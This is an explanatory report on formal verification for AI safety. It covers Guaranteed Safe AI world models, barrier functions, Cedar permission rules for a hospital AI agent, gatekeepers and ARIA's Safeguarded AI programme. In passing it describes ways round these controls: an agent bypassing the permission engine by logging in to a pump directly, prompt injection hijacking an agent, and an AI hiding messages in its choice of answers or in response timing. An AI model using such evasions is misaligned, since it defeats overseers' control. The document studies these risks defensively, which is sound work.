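**Rowhammer** is an attack that changes memory without writing to it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows. A program that repeatedly reads the same rows can disturb the charges in a neighbouring row and flip some bits there, even if the operating system doesn't let it access that row. The usual model of memory in a proof assumes that a value stays the same until an instruction changes it.

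Suppose the pump stores a cap of 500, and an attacker flips the bit worth 4,096. The cap becomes 4,596, and `limitDose` correctly limits the next dose to 4,596. The parameters of a verified neural network are just as exposed, since they are stored in the same kind of memory.

A model that includes bit flips also needs a limit on them that the hardware can enforce, because few useful theorems hold if any bit can change at any time. For example, if at most one stored copy of the cap can change between checks, a program can keep three copies and use the value that at least two of them share. We could prove that this works under that limit, but whether an attacker can flip bits in two copies between checks depends on the memory chips.

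### What did verification prevent?

The strongest evidence comes from the verified parts. Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the three systems implemented their protocols for agreeing on data, and found none. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. In a sample of 555 bug reports from one year for four widely used unverified systems, 12 concerned the protocol, with at least one for each system.

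Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more features and users, and their bug reports came from issue trackers instead of a deliberate search. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still impressive, because eight months of searching would probably have found at least one if there were any. The researchers attribute the absence to redundancy, since a mistake in verified code gets through only if the specification or the verifier also has a mistake that happens to hide it.

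Compilers offer a fairer comparison because researchers can run the same tests on all of them. In work that Fonseca and colleagues cite, Yang and colleagues tested 11 compilers with random programs and found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. According to the lean-zip post, none of those 11 bugs were in CompCert's verified optimisation passes, which rewrite programs to make them faster. Optimisation is a common source of compiler bugs, so this is good evidence that the proofs prevented some.

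The lean-zip result is harder to interpret. The code had none of the buffer overflows and similar memory errors that have been found in zlib for decades, but much of this is due to the Lean language, which prevents most such errors even without a theorem. The fuzzing was designed mainly to find crashes and memory errors, so it gives little evidence of what the theorem added.

Tests of ML-KEM haven't yet shown an advantage for verified code. *Cross checking post quantum KEM part 2* (2026) describes about 181 million comparisons between verified libraries, including libcrux, and unverified ones, with no disagreements. This supports Bhargavan's claim that libcrux's core calculations are right, but it also suggests that careful programmers can get them right without proofs. The tests could still have missed a rare error, which only a proof can rule out.

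Verification also makes testing more efficient. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were mostly in a few hundred lines where verified code interacts with everything else. They built a test suite that focuses on those lines and skips the verified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

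## Can the safety of a whole AI system be proved?

The proofs so far cover components, such as an image classifier, a compression library or a messaging protocol. If a hospital lets an AI system decide how much of a drug each patient gets, a guarantee that the system won't poison anyone depends on patients' bodies as well as on software.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general design for such guarantees. It has three parts:

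- A *world model* describes mathematically what can happen after each action the AI system takes.
- A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The theorem they need has this form:

> for every way the world can behave according to the world model: the probability that the AI system causes an unacceptable outcome ≤ ε

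For the hospital, an unacceptable outcome might be a drug level above 100 units in a patient's blood, and ε might be one in a million per day.

The world model has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Some events have known probabilities, such as the failure of a well-tested sensor. When nobody knows the probabilities, the model can only include a range of possible values. For example, a patient's body might clear between 20% and 40% of the drug each hour, with no information about which rates are more likely. The theorem must then hold for every rate in the range.

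A safety proof applies only to a model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this with a simple bound. If the chance that the model goes wrong at each step is at most δ, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. A system that makes one decision a minute takes 1,440 steps a day. If δ is one in a thousand, the proof guarantees only a 24% chance that the property holds for a whole day. To raise that to 99.9%, δ must be below about one in 1.4 million, and somebody has to justify that number with evidence about the world.

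Critics say the world is too complex for such models. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge of the world may also be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can interpret.

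### Is proof the only path?

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers that act only with a proof that the action meets agreed safety rules. The program that checks these proofs can be very small. One for the proof system Metamath has 300 lines of Python.

They expect that people using this scheme will generally deploy ordinary code rather than neural networks. Developers would train a network to discover an algorithm, use other AI tools to turn what it learned into code, and prove that code correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which an automated tool studied a network that had learned to add and wrote Python code for its algorithm. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The proof covers the extracted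 code, so users have to run that code instead of the network. Nobody has done anything similar for a large language model.

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path to safe, controllable AI at or above human level. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a statement can't be proved from a set of axioms, it is false in some world that fits those axioms. They conclude that if a system can't be proved safe, there must be a way to violate its safety, and a powerful enough AI may find it.

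But the world in which the statement is false may not be the real one. Suppose the pump's tank holds only 90 units and nobody can refill it, but the axioms don't mention this. Then we can't prove from them that the pump never delivers more than 100 units, even though no attacker can make it do so. There may also be a proof that nobody has found. So the lack of a proof is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that a system is unsafe.

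Their practical advice doesn't depend on the stronger claim. In the discussion of a 2024 critique on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro points out that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones.

### A formula for harm

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition of harm. Each outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good it is. The model also includes a default utility, which represents what people would normally expect in the situation. An action causes harm if two conditions hold:

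> the utility of the actual outcome < the default utility
>
> some other action would have led to a better outcome

Suppose the AI system gives a patient a dose of 50 units and the outcome has a utility of 0.5, while 20 units would have given 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the system harmed the patient. If the patient was already very ill and we set the default at 0.4, the system did not harm the patient, even though a much better dose was available. The formula, which Dalrymple and colleagues call a starting point, is precise, but doctors, patients and courts could dispute every number in it.

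Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that some harms are hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so there is no obvious formula for even a rule like "never misinform anyone".

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification doesn't have to include everything people value. It can name states that the system must never enter, such as a drug level above 100. This works where experts agree on a measurable limit. Ammann agrees that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, because language is too open-ended.

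A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can write a formula for which pixels show a pedestrian, but "the car never hits a pedestrian" is a statement about positions and speeds. To prove it, we still need to know how often the car's cameras miss someone.

### Models of bodies and people

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, and the physical world is much harder to describe. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. He cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

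Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Ammann answers that the model used in a safety proof must be cautious but need not be precise. Such a model, called a *sound over-approximation*, includes everything that can happen and usually some things that can't. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, and we don't need to simulate the body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and it would miss other dangers, such as a toxin that acts outside cells. She acknowledges that a full system of this kind is beyond current capabilities.

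In a reply to Ammann's post, Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board approves a list of DNA sequences and the synthesiser makes only those. Proving a theorem about the machine's software and hardware is much more achievable, but the board has to be right about every sequence on the list. This proposal is more modest than the one in the 2023 paper, which describes AI systems that produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans.

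We can model people cautiously too, by assuming they could do anything. The dose limiter's theorem already covers every request a nurse could make. But this approach can't prove a system safe when safety depends on somebody doing the right thing, because the nurse in the model could ignore every alarm.

An AI system might also manipulate the people who read its answers, or hide a message in which of several correct answers it gives. Ammann proposes proving that an answer is both correct and the only one possible. The system can then choose only whether to give that answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few useful tasks have exactly one correct answer, so she would also accept a limit on how much choice the system has. One commenter points out that the time the system takes to answer could still carry information.

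Dickson is less fair when he writes that most advocates expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martínez Suñé, who works on the British programme described below, replied that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues supports him.

### The large model itself

How much we can prove also depends on which part of an AI system we try to verify. The behaviour of a large model is the hardest to verify. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too big for formal verification. The results in earlier sections support this, since the bound on the whole network was uninformative even for a small language model.

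Even with more computing power, we would still need a formula that defines harmful text. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that safety through specification faces fundamental limits, partly because even simplified versions of the verification problem are NP-complete. That part of the argument is less decisive, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet verifiers often succeed.

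Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about large models and wants to verify their outputs instead. Omohundro describes a *gatekeeper*, a program that stands between the model and the world. The model must supply a proof that its proposed action meets the specification. The gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof fails, so nobody needs to understand how the model chose it.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem into the world model. A commenter below Ammann's post, apparently also Hatfield-Dodds, complains that advocates talk about narrow, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that it's important. This is fair, because a proof about a power grid doesn't make a general-purpose assistant safe. The commenter also claims that monitoring a running system would be pointless if we really had a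 guarantee. This is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong.

### A small controller with a barrier function

A guarantee is much more realistic for a small network that controls something we can model well. Suppose such a network chooses the pump's dose once an hour. Let x be the drug level in the patient's blood, and let r be the share of the drug that remains after an hour. The world model is

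> next x = r × x + dose, where r is between 0.6 and 0.8

The level starts at 50 or less, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 100.

A *barrier function* B gives each state a number and satisfies three conditions:

> B(x) ≤ 0 for every possible starting state x
>
> B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
>
> if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next x) ≤ 0, for every r in the range

The system starts where B is at most 0, and the last condition keeps it there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A loop invariant in Dafny works the same way.

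Suppose the trained network computes the dose as ReLU(38 − 0.3x). We can try B(x) = x − 80. The first two conditions hold, because B is at most −30 at the start and above 20 in every unsafe state. For the last condition, the worst case is r = 0.8 with x = 80:

> 0.8 × 80 + (38 − 0.3 × 80) = 64 + 14 = 78

Since 78 is less than 80, the condition holds, and the level never exceeds 80.

Real controllers have more inputs, and a suitable B can be too complicated to write by hand. Developers can then train a second network to act as B and use a network verifier to check the conditions. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and try again. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann recommends such *neural certificates* because checking one is much easier than finding it. The method still works best for small systems, like those in the verification competition's control-system benchmark.

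The proof also depends on the range for r. A patient with failing kidneys might clear only 5% of the drug each hour, so r would be 0.95. Starting from 50, the same controller would take this patient's level to about 102 in five hours. If we widened the range to include this patient, the proof would correctly fail.

A monitor could catch the problem earlier. From a level of 50, the controller gives 23 units, and the world model predicts a level between 53 and 63 an hour later. This patient's level would be 70.5, which is outside that range, so the pump could stop and call a nurse. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some systems can't simply stop. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup controller that can bring it to a safe halt.

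A backup also lets us use a large, unverified model. Before each dose, a simple program checks that

> 0.8 × x + dose ≤ 80

At a level of 70, this allows at most 24 units. If the large model outputs 30, the pump gives the small controller's dose of 17 instead. Ammann describes a general version of this design, in which an advanced controller keeps control only while the backup could still take over safely. We need a proof for the check and the backup, but not for the large model.

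### Permissions for an unverified agent

Many AI agents work mainly with software, such as email, databases and hospital records. Ordinary code can decide which actions they may take. Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for writing such rules, and Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, cites it as an example of industrial verification in Lean. Here are two rules for a hospital that uses an AI assistant:

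```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"ward-assistant",
  action == Action::"setDose",
  resource in Ward::"3"
)
when { context.units <= 50 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"setDose",
  resource
)
when { resource.locked };
```

The `permit` rule lets the assistant set doses of up to 50 units on the pumps in ward 3. The `forbid` rule stops everyone from setting a dose on a locked pump. Before each action, the hospital's software sends a request to Cedar's engine, which returns "allow" or "deny".

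AWS wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved that it follows this rule:

> the engine allows a request if and only if at least one permit rule applies to it and no forbid rule does

The engine therefore denies anything that nobody has explicitly permitted, and a new `permit` rule can never cancel a `forbid` rule.

A rule that causes an error doesn't apply, because Cedar skips it. If one pump's record had no entry for `locked`, for example, the `forbid` rule would fail and the engine would allow the dose. Cedar has a validator that catches such mistakes by comparing the rules with a description of the data. Another Lean theorem establishes that rules that pass this check can't cause most kinds of error, provided that the data match the description.

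The production engine is a separate program written in Rust. AWS has tested it against the Lean model on many random inputs, so the link between the proofs and the running program depends partly on testing.

We can also use a solver to prove a theorem about the hospital's own rules:

> for every request by the assistant to set a dose above 50 units: the engine denies it

This theorem makes no assumptions about the assistant, so it holds even if the assistant is a huge network that nobody understands, or if an attacker has taken control of it with instructions hidden in a document. But the guarantee depends on every action going through the engine and on the hospital's software reporting the dose and the pump correctly. If the assistant can also log in to the pump's computer directly, it can bypass the check.

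Suppose the patient in bed 4 is a small child, for whom 50 units would be fatal, and the assistant requests 50 units. The engine correctly allows the request because the pump is in ward 3 and isn't locked. The child dies even though every theorem is still true.

The hospital could add a limit based on weight. But the assistant could still give a drug the child is allergic to, or repeat a permitted dose too often, as with the dose limiter. The hospital can close each gap once somebody has thought of it. Closing every gap would require rules that define what harms a patient, a problem that the general definition of harm did not solve.

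A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives an example that involves only software. We can prove that a program resists attack, but it is much harder to prove that the program never harms anything else. For example, it could send a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody's database, even though any sensible set of rules would permit each request.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

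The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were to work on such guarantees.

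ARIA has since changed direction twice. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million plan to train specialised AI systems for the programme and put the money into open-source tools for formal modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without specialised training. He was largely right about proofs, since general-purpose models such as Claude wrote many of those described in earlier sections.

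In 2026 ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that control physical processes and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this assumption proved false. Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director that year, adds in the programme's revised thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

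Some work on physical systems continues, because existing projects are running to their planned end. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools.

ARIA's decision to give up on physical systems doesn't settle the argument with Dickson, because it wasn't based on anyone showing that good world models are impossible. But the decision does move the programme towards software, where he already expected verification to be useful, and leaves fewer projects that could prove him wrong about the physical world. He had also predicted that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with models and specifications.

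The new focus has a good precedent. In an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components, including the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for December 2026 lists eight new cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, each team that builds a system can receive £2.5–3.5 million, and a separate team will use AI tools to attack it. The projects are too new to judge, but the attacking team can look for gaps in the specifications and assumptions, which a proof checker can't do.
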